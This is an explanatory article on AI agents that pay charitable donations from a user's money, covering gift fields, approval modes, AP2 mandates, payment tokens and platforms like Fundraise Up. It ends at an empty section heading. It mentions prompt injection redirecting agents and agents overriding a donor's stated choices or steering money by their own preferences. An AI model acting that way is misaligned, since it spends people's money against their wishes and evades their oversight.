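# AI agents that make charitable donations with a user's money

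## What happens when an AI agent makes a donation

An agentic donation is a gift to charity in which an AI agent carries out at least part of the transaction for the donor. The agent is software built on a language model that can open web pages, fill in forms, send requests to other companies' systems and, if it has a means of payment, pay. Before 2026, assistants such as ChatGPT could suggest a charity but usually did no more than provide a link. During 2026, several fundraising platforms and payment companies connected these assistants to the checkout.

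How much the agent decides depends on how much the donor specifies, and its role can be small. In September 2026 Trussell, a British charity that supports food banks, received a monthly gift that a donor had set up by chatting with an agent on the website of GoCardless, a bank payments company. Trussell says it was the first UK donation to go entirely through an AI agent. But according to *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity* (Lake, 2026), the donor chose the amount, typed in the bank details and authorized the Direct Debit mandate (an instruction that lets an organization collect payments from a bank account), while the agent explained the charity's work and collected the donor's answers.

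### The parties and the gift fields

Six parties are usually involved in such a gift. The donor owns the money and gives the instruction, and the agent carries it out. The model developer trained the agent's language model, and that training can influence what the model chooses when the donor leaves a decision open. The charity receives the money, normally through a donation platform, which is a company that hosts donation forms, keeps records and issues receipts. A payment provider holds the donor's card or bank details and moves the funds.

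Make-A-Wish's *donation guide for AI agents* describes how an agent can donate to the charity, which is American and grants wishes to critically ill children. The agent connects to the charity's donation platform, Fundraise Up, through an MCP server, a service that offers tools to AI agents using an open standard called the Model Context Protocol. The payment comes from the donor's Link wallet, which is run by the payments company Stripe. One company can also have several roles in a donation. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT, runs the agents and, since November 2026, supplies a wallet that lets them pay without seeing the user's card details, according to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

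A gift field is a detail that a donation needs before anyone can pay it. The obvious fields are cause, charity, amount, currency and frequency. A gift may also need a campaign (a particular appeal) or a designation (the fund or purpose within the charity that gets the money). Fee cover is an extra sum to offset the cost of processing the payment, and a platform tip is a voluntary payment to the platform. Some tax systems need a declaration from the donor. In Britain, a Gift Aid declaration lets the charity reclaim tax on the gift. Lake found no published account of whether anyone collected one for the Trussell donation. Marketing consent is the donor's permission for the charity to send them appeals.

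The last field is the funding source. An agent that already has a linked card could use it and overlook an account the donor had set up for giving. Boston Children's Hospital, for example, also invites gifts of shares and gifts from retirement accounts and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account owned by a sponsoring charity, which decides on grants that the donor recommends. Organizers estimated that money from these funds rose by 44% on GivingTuesday 2026, the annual day of charity appeals after Thanksgiving (Los Angeles Times, *Americans gave $4.4 billion on GivingTuesday as participation rose from last year*, 2026).

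In *Agentic Giving*, Fundraise Up co-founder Smirnov (2026) lists nine questions raised by the instruction "Donate $50 to the flood response", including which legal entity should receive the money, which fraud and sanctions checks apply, and who handles a refund.

### One instruction, eleven fields

Suppose a donor tells her assistant, "Give $50 a month to something that helps children's health." She has said something about three of the eleven fields. The agent could infer another three, at least in part, from what it knows about her. The other five are open.

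| Gift field | Status | What is still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stated | "Children's health" covers hospital care, vaccination, cleft surgery, research and much else |
| Charity | Open | Any organization that fits the cause |
| Campaign or designation | Open | Depends on the charity |
| Amount | Stated | Whether $50 is the gift or the whole charge |
| Currency | Inferable | US dollars if she lives in the United States; Canada and Australia use the same sign |
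| Frequency | Stated | Start date and end date |
| Fee cover | Open | A yes takes the charge above $50 |
| Platform tip | Open | A yes takes the charge above $50 |
| Tax declaration | Partly inferable | Her country suggests which scheme applies, but only she can make the declaration |
| Marketing consent | Open | Her words have no bearing on it |
| Funding source | Inferable | Clear if she has linked only one; otherwise open |

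Even "a month" is ambiguous. She may want to set up a recurring gift to one charity, which then collects $50 each month without further action by the agent. Or she may want to give the agent a monthly budget and have it choose where to donate each time. The two arrangements need quite different permissions.

### Three modes of handing over the gift

How many of these fields fall to the agent depends on how she lets it act.

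With a prefilled link, the agent writes the donor's choices into the web address of a donation form, and she opens the form, checks it and pays. *URL API*, Fundraise Up's manual for these links, lists parameters for amount, currency, frequency and designation, so her request would produce an address containing "amount=50" and "recurring=monthly". According to *Agentic Giving*, Fundraise Up's help page for charities, the agent picks the campaign it considers the closest match and passes on the values the donor named, and she makes the remaining choices at checkout. By then the agent has filled in two of the biggest choices, the charity and the campaign. The manual lists no parameter for fee cover, tip or marketing consent, so those are left to the page and the donor. She can usually change what the agent filled in, though some platforms, including Fundraise Up and WeGive (*Checkout URL Parameters*),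 allow values to be locked.

In the draft mode, the agent prepares the whole gift and the user approves it before any money moves. Under Make-A-Wish's guide, the agent matches her purpose to a campaign, offers the suggested amounts, opens a draft on Fundraise Up's server and asks whether she wants to cover the fee. It shows her a summary, and she then approves the payment in her own wallet. Her approval releases a scoped payment token, which replaces her card details and is limited by such things as amount, payee or time. The agent may have proposed the contents of any field in the draft, and she can catch an error only if the confirmation prompt, the request for approval before the agent acts, shows that field and she reads it.

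This route could not fulfill her request for $50 a month, because it accepts only one-time gifts. One campaign in the guide advertises a fivefold match on the donor's first monthly gift but accepts only single gifts through an agent. An agent that changed $50 a month to a single $50 gift would be overriding what she had specified. The prescribed summary begins by calling the gift one-time, however, so an attentive donor could stop it.

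Standing authority removes that last check. Spending authority is permission for an agent to pay from the donor's funds within stated limits, and standing authority covers future payments without a new approval for each. Such arrangements appeared first in retail. Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports, though approval of every purchase remains the default, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy w USA* (2026). OpenAI also expects its users to approve purchases in advance, within a spending cap, a type of goods or a period, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026). For giving, *Practice makes perfect*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes an experiment in which people set aside a limited donation budget that their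 agents may or may not allocate. Within such a budget, the agent can fill in nearly every field, including when to give and whether to give at all. A spending cap limits the possible loss but does not determine which charity gets the money.

A recurring gift does not by itself give an agent standing authority to spend the user's money. Trussell's donor authorized the repeated collection of a fixed sum for one charity, and the agent gained no power to spend anything later.

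Fundraise Up's accounts differ on how much the agent chooses. Smirnov writes that the agent conveys the donor's intent but does not create it. A marketing page with the same title, *Agentic Giving*, describes assistants that complete the donation and choose the amount, frequency and organization based on what the charity has published on its website. Both descriptions could fit the $50 request, because the donor intends to help children's health but that intention does not specify a charity.

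### How an open field gets filled

A value can come from the model's training, from the donation page, from stored memory of the user, or from asking her.

A value default is a preference acquired in training that decides something the donor left open. Given $50 for "children's health", a model that favors measured cost-effectiveness might fund malaria prevention abroad, while one that favors familiar names might give to a large American hospital. Both are defensible readings of the donor's words, so the influence would be hard to detect from a single gift. Experiments are needed to test whether current models have such preferences and whether they still affect the choice when a donor gives a real instruction.

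A page preset is a value that the donation page or platform fills in beforehand. Fee cover is a good example because platforms treat it so differently:

- Fundraise Up's *Transaction costs* lists five settings, and under the one that new campaigns get, an AI system decides for each donor whether to tick the box in advance.
- BetterWorld opts donors in, as Jauch, in *Can I choose if I want donors to cover the fees*, explains.
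- Charities on Give Lively can switch on fee cover and a tip to the platform together, according to Give Lively's *Transaction fee coverage by default now available*.
- CauseVox's *Cover fees* includes a mandatory setting that the donor cannot untick.

So the same instruction can cost her different sums depending on which software her charity uses. Donation amounts can also be preset. Zeffy selects the third of four suggested amounts by default, according to its *Donation Campaigns*. Most of Make-A-Wish's campaigns suggest amounts that start at $75. Under the guide, the agent offers these amounts and also records the amount exactly as the donor stated it, so a donor who said $50 could still be shown a menu without that amount.

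An agent can also get the currency wrong, which is harder to notice. Transforming Cleft, a Canadian charity whose work plainly fits "children's health", has a *donation guide for AI agents*. Three of its four campaigns default to Canadian dollars when the donor names no currency. Her "$50" could therefore become 50 Canadian dollars, which is less than an American would have meant. All four campaigns have the same name, so she couldn't tell which one the agent had picked from a prompt that gives the campaign's name.

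Presets seem to influence human donors. In a 26-day test in 2024 with 600,000 visitors, Fundraise Up showed half of them its standard default frequency and the other half a default chosen by an AI system, either one-time or monthly. Recurring conversions rose by about 27% with the AI-chosen default, according to Fundraise Up's *Smart donation frequency defaults*. The exact figure should be treated with caution because the company sells the feature and gives no margin of error. The test also didn't measure how agents respond to the same presets. Agents will encounter them, though, because the AI-chosen default is switched on for every new campaign that offers both one-time and monthly gifts, according to Fundraise Up's *Frequencies*.

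Stored memory of the user can work better than either of these because it is at least about her. An assistant may have a record that she supports the hospital that treated her son, that she gives through a donor-advised fund, or that she dislikes marketing email. But it may also mistake a one-time gift in memory of a colleague for a lasting preference, and an old record of her country of residence could lead it to use the wrong tax scheme.

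The last way to fill an open field is to ask the donor. Smirnov imagines a donor, Maya, who wants to help after a flood. Her assistant asks whether she cares more about emergency shelter or long-term rebuilding, then compares three organizations. She asks about one of them and says "Give $50 each month". The assistant shows her the recipient, amount, frequency, purpose, payment method and cancellation terms, and she confirms. Maya's instruction is nearly the same as the one in the running example, but she gives it after choosing the charity, so the most important field is already settled. The assistant still chose which three organizations to show her. Asking about every field would also recreate the donation form in the chat, so a workable design has to ask about some fields and settle others by rule. Make-A-Wish's guide does this sensibly. The agent has to ask about the processing fee and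 can't confirm the draft until the donor answers, while marketing consent is set to off.

A receipt would show the charity's name but not which of the four had supplied it. Identifying the source requires either a record of where each value came from or a comparison of many gifts.

### Why payment changes the problem

If an assistant only recommends a poor charity, the donor can ignore the recommendation, look the charity up, or ask someone else. The draft mode keeps much of that protection, since she can still refuse. Once the money has gone, she has fewer options. OpenAI says its wallet preserves card protections for eligible disputes, and ETV Bharat gives the example of an item that arrives faulty. A gift to a genuine charity that she would not have chosen is hard to dispute on similar grounds, because the charity received the money as it should have. One Make-A-Wish campaign's terms make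 donations non-refundable. Fundraise Up notes that payment processors keep their fees even when a charity agrees to a refund, so the charity is left with less money than it had before the gift.

If many people give loose instructions to the same model and it favors one organization, a lot of money could go there without any of them having chosen it. A human adviser with the same bias would advise far fewer people.

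A recurring gift repeats any mistake made in the first payment. The donor's $50, charged monthly, comes to $600 in a year, and a ticked fee box that adds $2 to each payment adds $24. Some gifts continue indefinitely, such as a daily gift on Fundraise Up when the end date has been cleared. Once the donor notices the payments, she can cancel future ones, but she would have to ask for a refund of those already made.

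## What payment protocols record about the donor's permission

A donor can give permission in one sentence, but someone has to turn that sentence into a record that other companies can check before a wallet or card network moves money based on it. Payment and technology companies have published several standards for such records since September 2025. These standards show what a donor could authorize and later prove. They are weaker evidence of what happens in practice, because some of the systems they describe aren't running yet.

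The most detailed of these protocols is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets standards for passwordless sign-in, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* and PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. AP2's sample agents demonstrate the design using mock payment companies, so no money moves. Google designed AP2 for shopping, and it has fields for merchants and catalog items but none specific to donations. In a donation, the charity or its platform would act as the merchant.

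### Two mandates, open or closed

AP2 records permission in mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy or pay. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the record and whether it has changed since.

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant verifies it. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account to charge. The user's wallet, the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network verify the payment mandate.

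Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorizes one specific transaction, such as $50 from a particular card to a particular hospital today. An open mandate sets limits on future transactions, such as up to $50 a month to any charity on a list.

The agent drafts the contents of both mandates, and the user reviews them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model. The trusted surface may then sign with the user's own key, if she holds a digital credential from an outside issuer, or the company that provides the agent may sign with its key after its screen has obtained her consent. A charity or wallet that checks the company's signature is relying on the company's claim that she agreed. AP2 requires the company to keep its key inaccessible to the agent, but it also lets one company fill several or all of the roles. The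 specimen open mandates in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* carry the agent provider's key.

### When the donor is there to approve

With the donor present, a gift under AP2 would go like this:

1. The assistant assembles the gift with the charity's system, which signs the finished checkout and sends it back.
2. The assistant drafts a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the checkout afterwards.
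3. The trusted surface shows the donor the contents. She identifies herself, for example with a biometric check, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the payment mandate to her wallet, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
5. The assistant sends the token and the checkout mandate to the charity. The charity compares the mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment.
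6. The charity's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout, then takes the payment.
7. The processor and the charity each return a signed receipt.

The payment receipt holds the status, the issuer, the time, a payment ID and, if the payment succeeded, confirmation numbers from the processor and the network. The charity's receipt has an order number instead. Each receipt also contains a hash of the closed mandate it was issued for, so a reader can later match the receipt to the mandate. Neither receipt has a field for why the agent proposed this charity or where the values came from.

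In this flow, the donor has approved one recipient and one amount. The donation platform determines which other gift fields her approval covers, because AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to the commerce system around it. If the platform includes the campaign, the fee cover and the marketing consent in the checkout, the hash fixes those too; otherwise, the signed record does not contain them.

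### When the agent pays alone

When the donor won't be present for the payment, she first approves a set of constraints in open mandates. The mandates tie these constraints to the agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. When the agent later finds a gift it considers suitable, it writes the closed mandates, signs them itself, and presents them together with the open ones. Ordinary code then runs the checks. The charity tests the checkout against the constraints in the checkout mandate, and the wallet tests the payment against those in the payment mandate. Any constraint the checking software doesn't recognize counts as failed.

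This arrangement lets the charity help decide whether it qualifies for the donor's money. The wallet also checks the payee, but only if the payment mandate limits who can be paid.

A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can send back an error that brings the user into the session to approve the final checkout. A charity offered an unrestricted $50 has much less reason to do this than a ticket seller with three kinds of seats, where the wrong choice may lead to a return.

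Under AP2's privacy rules, the agent has to reveal only the parts of an open mandate that a check needs. A charity on a list of ten could read its own entry but would see only hashes in place of the other nine names. The charity might guess from the number of hashes that the donor had left the agent a choice, but AP2 also lets the trusted surface add decoy hashes, which would make the count unreliable.

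The designers justify these precautions by assuming that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message redirects an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a possible attacker. According to their threat model, the constraints limit the damage from a bad choice, and the designers don't try to make the agent choose well.

Monthly giving does not fit this scheme well. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour, but monthly giving needs a mandate that lasts a year or more. One rule forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first presentation was rejected. Another part of the same specification lets an agent reuse a payment mandate every month. Read literally, the first rule would block the second monthly gift because the first gift was accepted. An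 implementer would have to decide which provision to follow.

### What the first version recorded

The September 2025 version of AP2 had three mandates. Users signed a cart mandate listing the exact purchase if they were present, or an intent mandate describing what they wanted if they would be away. A separate payment mandate showed the card network that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. According to AP2's roadmap, version 0.1 was meant for purchases with the user present, and full support for absent users and recurring payments was planned for later.

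Version 0.2 replaces the cart mandate with the closed checkout mandate, and the intent mandate with the open checkout mandate. The payment mandate now has its own limits, including the monthly recurrence needed for a regular gift.

The old intent mandate could include a "Prompt Playback", the agent's understanding of the request in natural language, and the user signed it. For the donor in the example, it might have read "Give $50 a month to a charity that helps children's health". If the agent had then paid an animal shelter, anyone comparing that sentence with the payment would have seen the mismatch. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat its understanding to an absent user and get her approval, but the new mandates list no field for the sentence. A likely reason is that ordinary code must now be able to test every constraint, and such code can't judge whether a charity helps children's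 health.

### Tokens good for one payment

Stripe's Link wallet and the Agentic Commerce Protocol put the limits into the payment credential itself, in the form of a scoped payment token.

With Link, the user gives the agent access to her wallet. For each purchase, the agent submits a spend request, and she gets a notification and approves or refuses the request on Link's website or in its app. Link releases a credential, either a one-time card number or a shared payment token, only after she approves. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, published in April 2026, describes limits on amount, currency and merchant. At that time, every request needed the user's review, and Stripe was planning to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without their review.

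Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* says the agent must supply an amount and a "context", a description of the purchase that helps the user understand what she is approving. The agent writes the context, which serves roughly the same purpose as the old Prompt Playback. When requesting a card number, the agent identifies the recipient by the merchant's name and web address. When requesting a shared payment token, it must use the seller's ID on Stripe's network. The system rejects a typed name, which removes one way for an agent to mislabel the recipient.

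The sample request in Stripe's *Pay machine-payment businesses* resembles a donation. Its context describes a contribution to a climate project at the customer's request but doesn't name the project. A donor who approved a request on that sentence alone would know the cause and the amount but not who was getting the money. Whether the donor learns this depends largely on how clearly the approval screen shows the seller.

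The amount shown in Link is the one the user approved, and the final charge comes later. Link's help page directs users to its support staff for problems such as a charge above the approved amount. Users have to take complaints about a wrong item to the merchant.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol is a standard for purchases through AI assistants. In OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the merchant's payment processor receives the card details with a set of limits and returns a token that works once, within those limits. The sample in Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* includes a maximum of 10000 cents ($100), a currency, a checkout session, a merchant and an expiry time. Adyen, a payment processor, lists all of these as mandatory in its documentation. It also requires a reason for the token, and the only one it lists is "one_time".

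That makes the token much more restrictive than an open AP2 mandate, but it can't cover the donor's monthly instruction. She would need a new token for each gift or a separate recurring arrangement with the charity.

### Limits compared

| Limit | AP2 open payment mandate (v0.2) | Stripe Link credential | Agentic Commerce Protocol token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-payment cap | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory |
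| Cumulative cap | Optional budget | None; the user approves each request (April 2026) | None; the token works once |
| Expiry | Optional | Ends after one use | Mandatory, and ends after one use |
| Allowed payees | Optional list | One seller per request | One merchant |
| Recurrence | Optional, from daily to annually, or on demand | None | None |
| Revocation | No standard cancellation message; the agent should let the user manage active mandates | The user can disconnect the agent | Lapses after use or at expiry |

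The table compares the limits a user can set. AP2 offers the most because it also allows the agent the most freedom. A Link credential needs no budget as long as the donor approves every payment. Under a standing AP2 mandate, the agent can pay without asking her again, so her protection depends entirely on the optional limits.

Payment protocols are weakest on revocation, which a donor needs if she changes her mind. AP2 recommends that the agent notify the user while it acts alone and give her a way to manage active mandates. If another company runs her trusted surface, AP2 suggests that the surface could offer the same control, but it does not specify the mechanics.

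### Card networks and stablecoins

The card networks are building their own versions, including Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay. The framework from their competitor American Express is the easiest to compare with AP2. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) dates its release to 13 October. The customer approves instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget. Amex's system then creates an ID for those instructions and a token that represents their main limits, and the agent exchanges the token for a payment credential that replaces the card number. According to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*, the approved instructions set the scope of that credential, and the card issuer sees the instructions before the purchase. Amex said in October that the framework had no live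 integrations yet.

Mastercard's contribution to the common standards is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and gave to the FIDO Alliance alongside AP2. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, AP2 defines what the user has allowed, and Verifiable Intent turns that into evidence that a bank, a network or a merchant can each check without relying on the agent company's private logs. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often on her device, and records the limits she set. It can also show different parts of the record to different parties. For instance, a charity would need to see the terms of the gift, and the card issuer would need to see the limits on the payment.

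In ordinary card payments, merchants, banks and networks don't routinely exchange information on what a consumer authorized an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework in 2026 that proposes shared "Intent Services" where companies could register a consumer's instructions and look them up before, during and after a payment.

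EMVCo singles out recurring purchases and cumulative budgets as cases that may need such a shared record. Enforcing a $600 budget, for example, requires knowing how much the agent has already spent. AP2 defines the sum but sets up no common ledger. If the mandate doesn't restrict the agent to one card or account, a faulty agent could present the mandate to two wallets, and each wallet might count only the payments it had handled. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to do this, and wallets and networks may reject overlapping mandates, but a wallet can't reject an overlap it can't detect.

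Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. The x402 standard supports stablecoin payments over the internet. AP2 works with any payment method, and its samples include an agent that pays through x402 while the user is away. In that setup, the AP2 mandate contains the donor's limits, and x402 only handles the payment. A budget or payee list would therefore apply in the same way to card and stablecoin donations, provided that whoever releases the funds runs the same checks.

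### The $50 instruction as a mandate

Suppose the donor who said "Give $50 a month to something that helps children's health" signs open mandates on 1 January 2027 and leaves the rest to her assistant. A careful assistant could write them like this:

```
OPEN CHECKOUT MANDATE
  allowed merchants:   [the assistant's list of charities]
  line items:          one donation
  agent key:           this assistant only
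  expires:             31 December 2027

OPEN PAYMENT MANDATE
  amount:              exactly 50.00 USD per payment
  recurrence:          monthly, at most 12 payments
  budget:              600.00 USD in total
  allowed payees:      [the same list of charities]
  payment method:      her usual card
  reference:           the checkout mandate above
  agent key:           this assistant only
  expires:             31 December 2027
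```

These fields settle several questions that her sentence left open. The currency has to match, so the payment would fail the check if the charity's form switched her to Canadian dollars. A fixed $50 is the total charge, so if the donation page adds $2 for fees, the wallet refuses the $52 payment. To avoid failed payments, an assistant might ask for a limit of $55 instead, but the extra $5 could then go to any options the page had ticked in advance.

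AP2 defines the limit on each payment in cents, so $50 is written as 5000, but a short example for the same field contains 100.50. Its example budget is 1000.00, with no unit. A programmer who entered the $600 budget in cents, as 60000, could create a budget of $60,000.

AP2 defines two constraints for checkout mandates and eight for payment mandates. None of them describes a purpose, so a donor's choice of "children's health" can't be recorded as a constraint. The assistant has to either list the permitted payees by name or leave out the payee limit. Without that limit, the payment check would not distinguish a hospital from a hardware store.

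Two charities on the assistant's list, one that prevents malaria abroad and one that runs a large American children's hospital, can each receive exactly 50 US dollars a month from her usual card. Both pass every check, and the wallet has no basis for choosing between them. The agent makes the choice, and any value default in its model could determine where all twelve monthly donations go.

AP2 allows new types of constraint, so a donation platform could define one for the cause. The constraint would have to specify a test that ordinary code can run, probably by looking up a charity's category in an official register, and every charity and wallet in the chain would need to recognize it. That would exclude the hardware store, but the malaria charity and the hospital might well both pass as health charities.

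A narrower list is the more reliable fix. If the list names only the hospital, her signature covers the hospital by name, and the agent can't send the money elsewhere without failing the check. But the assistant already made its choice when it drafted the list, and how much its preferences mattered depends on what it showed her before she signed.

### The largest possible loss

The most money that can go to charities the donor wouldn't have chosen under one mandate is the cap on each payment multiplied by the number of payments allowed, or the budget if that is lower.

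With monthly payments and an expiry on 31 December, the agent can pay on the first day of each month, twelve times in all:

$50 × 12 = $600

If the mandate ran until the same hour on 1 January 2028, the end date might allow a thirteenth payment, which would bring the total to $650. The $600 budget would still stop it, because the wallet adds each new payment to the earlier ones and compares the sum with the limit.

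AP2 makes the expiry date, the budget and the maximum number of payments optional, and without any of them the total has no limit. At $50 a month, it would reach $3,000 after five years and keep growing until somebody stopped the payments or the card failed. An expiry date alone doesn't always limit the total, because AP2 also lets an agent pay "on demand", with no set interval between payments. Under that setting, a $50 cap on each payment and a twelve-month expiry don't limit the yearly total unless there is also a budget or a maximum number of payments.

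So constraints limit the damage, as the designers claim, only if the mandate contains the right ones. The donor's assistant drafts the mandate, and if it leaves out the budget, the mandate she is given to sign is still valid.

### What a valid signature proves

In a dispute, AP2's verification steps are to recompute the hashes, confirm that the receipts match the mandates, and repeat the checks on the limits. If everything matches, the records can serve as evidence of what the user and the companies saw. Whether they also count as the user's consent is a legal question. These checks require the records, but AP2 has no automated way to retrieve the checkout mandate, which only the agent or the merchant may be able to supply.

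If the donor approved a gift in person and signed with her own key, valid records are good evidence that she authorized that payment to that charity. If the agent's provider signed for her, the records prove that the provider vouched for her approval. For a gift the agent made alone, they prove that the agent had a valid mandate and stayed within its limits, but not that the donor would have chosen the same charity.

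The dispute guidance released with the first version of AP2 covers two kinds of error. In one, the agent picks the wrong item and the user approves it, so the signed cart records both the mistake and her approval. In the other, the agent acts on its own and breaks the user's stated conditions, so the purchase doesn't match them. Neither covers an agent that gives to a malaria charity when the donor had a hospital in mind, if it kept to all her conditions and she never approved the final choice.

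American Express's plans to protect cardholders against agent errors have a similar limit. Under its published terms, it may reject claims where the purchase intent was "subjective or non-verifiable", with "best" and "really nice" given as examples. Laurence Booth, who worked at Amex for 16 years and now runs the payments company Trust Payments, told ABC Money that establishing what a customer wanted remains one of the industry's hardest questions. If the money went elsewhere, a donor who asked for "something that helps children's health" would have to argue about what she meant, while one who named the hospital could point to its name in the mandate.

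## Donation systems in live use

By the end of 2026, at least four companies had systems that let people donate through an AI agent. Fundraise Up, Donorbox and Daffy offer theirs in the United States, and GoCardless runs one for Trussell in Britain. These systems rely on wallet approvals, bank forms and prepaid accounts, which are simpler than AP2's open mandates. Nearly all the public information about them comes from the companies. It is good evidence of what the companies built and which choices they leave to the agent, but weak evidence of how often agents follow instructions or donors catch mistakes.

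### Fundraise Up's instruction file

AI assistants usually can't read an online donation form, because the form loads its contents in the visitor's browser. Fundraise Up's help page gives this as the reason its software generates a plain-text instruction file for each charity, which it rebuilds every 15 minutes. An administrator at the charity switches the feature on, accepts the terms and adds a visible link to the file in the homepage footer. Assistants find the file by following that link, much as a search engine would.

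Fundraise Up's accounts of the feature changed quickly. On 30 July, the company announced "Agentic Giving" as a category without naming a product (Fundraise Up, 2026). The launch post of 8 September, *Nonprofits can now raise more with Agentic Giving from Fundraise Up* (Funk, 2026), described only the prefilled link, with the donor finishing on the charity's own page. But Transforming Cleft's guide, dated five days earlier, already explained how to pay inside the chat. In November the help page still stated that an assistant "is not part of the payment", although it also explained how charities could filter for gifts made in the chat. The quoted statement is probably left over from the version that only had links.

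Each file lists at most 25 campaigns. If a charity has more, the file defaults to the 25 with the most donations over the last 30 days, which puts new appeals at a disadvantage. In September, according to Fundraise Up's product page, charities couldn't pick campaigns individually. By November, they could exclude some or list only the ones they selected. Campaigns that accept only recurring gifts never appear.

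Under Transforming Cleft's guide, the agent first identifies the charity and purpose the donor has in mind. If the purpose clearly matches one campaign, the agent selects it without asking her. If several match, or she gave no purpose, it has to show her the options. If no campaign in the file fits, the agent can request the charity's other campaigns from Fundraise Up's server, then search the company's whole network by keyword. If that search returns other organizations, the agent has to tell her. A search for children's health, for example, would cover only charities that use Fundraise Up. The help page describes a more cautious fallback, where the agent sends the donor to the charity's general giving page.

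The agent's choice of campaign also affects which suggested amounts the donor sees. Transforming Cleft has four campaigns with the same name and almost the same description. Three suggest 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1000, in that order, while the fourth suggests 299, 598, 897, 50, 110 and 250. The agent has to show every amount exactly as listed, so a donor could see either 25 or 299 first, depending on which campaign the agent picked. All four campaigns also accept a custom amount.

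These lists are at least the same for everyone. The agent file leaves out a feature that Fundraise Up advertises for ordinary web checkouts, in which software tailors the suggested amounts to each visitor. The software uses signals such as location, device and time of day to get the largest gift that person is likely to make.

### From draft to payment

Under Make-A-Wish's guide, once the donor has chosen a campaign, the agent opens a draft for a one-time gift and asks whether she wants to cover the processing fee. The agent must tell her the fee provided by the server and may not calculate the fee or the total itself.

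The agent then shows her a summary and a fixed disclosure. The disclosure gives the amount, currency, charity and campaign, explains how the charity will use her information, and states that marketing opt-in is off. It has no field for the fee or the total. Unless the agent adds them to its own summary, a donor who agreed to cover a $2 fee might see "$50" in the chat and not see the $52 total until it appears in her wallet. The guide doesn't require the agent to wait for a reply to the summary, so the only approval required for the payment is the one she gives in her wallet.

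The payment itself goes as follows:

1. The agent confirms the draft, which locks the details.
2. It requests a scoped payment token from Link, and the donor approves the payment in her Link wallet. The agent checks for her approval every few seconds and gives up after about ten minutes.
3. It passes the token to Fundraise Up, which charges her. The request carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated request and avoid charging her twice.
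4. It keeps checking the payment status until the server reports "paid" or "failed". The guide warns that a successful reply in the previous step doesn't prove that the payment went through.
5. If the payment failed, the agent offers another attempt or a link to a prefilled donation page. If it succeeded, the agent thanks her, without inventing claims about what her money will buy.

Software enforces some of these safeguards. According to Fundraise Up's FAQ from October, the assistant can't charge more than the donor approved, use options the campaign doesn't support, or process the same gift twice. Other safeguards are only instructions that a language model is supposed to follow, such as asking when several campaigns match and disclosing that a search result belongs to another charity. The fee question relies on both kinds of safeguard. The server won't confirm the draft without a yes or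 a no, but it can't detect whether the donor or the agent supplied the answer.

The wallet approval also depends on Stripe, which is separate from the charity and Fundraise Up. Stripe plans to allow purchases without review, with users approving only exceptions to their own rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Stripe Launches Link Wallet Powered by AI* (2026). If the plan covered donations, a gift within the user's rules might go through without a wallet prompt, even if the charity changed nothing.

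To set up a monthly gift, the donor has to follow the assistant's link and finish on the charity's page. The assistant can't increase, pause or cancel the gift afterwards, so the donor has to do that in the charity's donor portal.

A separate feature lets an assistant in the donor's browser go through the checkout on the charity's website for her. This feature has its own switch and stays on if the charity turns off Agentic Giving. The assistant presumably gets the ordinary donation form, including anything the page has already filled in.

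Charities can see which gifts came through an agent, and their reports break down revenue by assistant. Fundraise Up doesn't store the donor's conversation with the agent, so a charity can't tell whether the donor asked for the charity by name or accepted the agent's suggestion.

### Donorbox and the search for a charity

Fundraise Up's guide assumes that the donor has chosen, or almost chosen, a charity. Donorbox, another donation platform, lets agents help donors find one. *Agentic Donations* (Holt, 2026) describes Donorbox's connection to Stripe Directory, a listing that agents can search. A donor might ask for "an organization focused on animal welfare in Texas". The agent searches the directory and recommends a matching Donorbox campaign, and the donor confirms an amount. The agent then pays from her Link wallet or gives her a checkout page with her contact details already filled in.

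Charities with a US Stripe account can get early access. Holt names several agents that work with the system, including Meta's Muse. Stripe announced in September that Muse can pay from a US consumer's Link wallet.

In this flow, the donor names a cause and the agent proposes a charity. The donor can refuse, but may see only one suggestion. The search covers only charities in the directory. Holt doesn't explain how the directory orders its matches, so a charity might come up repeatedly because of the directory, the model or the wording of the charity's own campaign.

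Many other links between charities and AI assistants don't move money. Benevity, a software company, and Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on charities, launched connectors for Anthropic's Claude in late 2025, mainly as research tools. Fundraise Up has a second MCP server, for charity staff, which can read donation records but can't create or change them.

### GoCardless and Trussell

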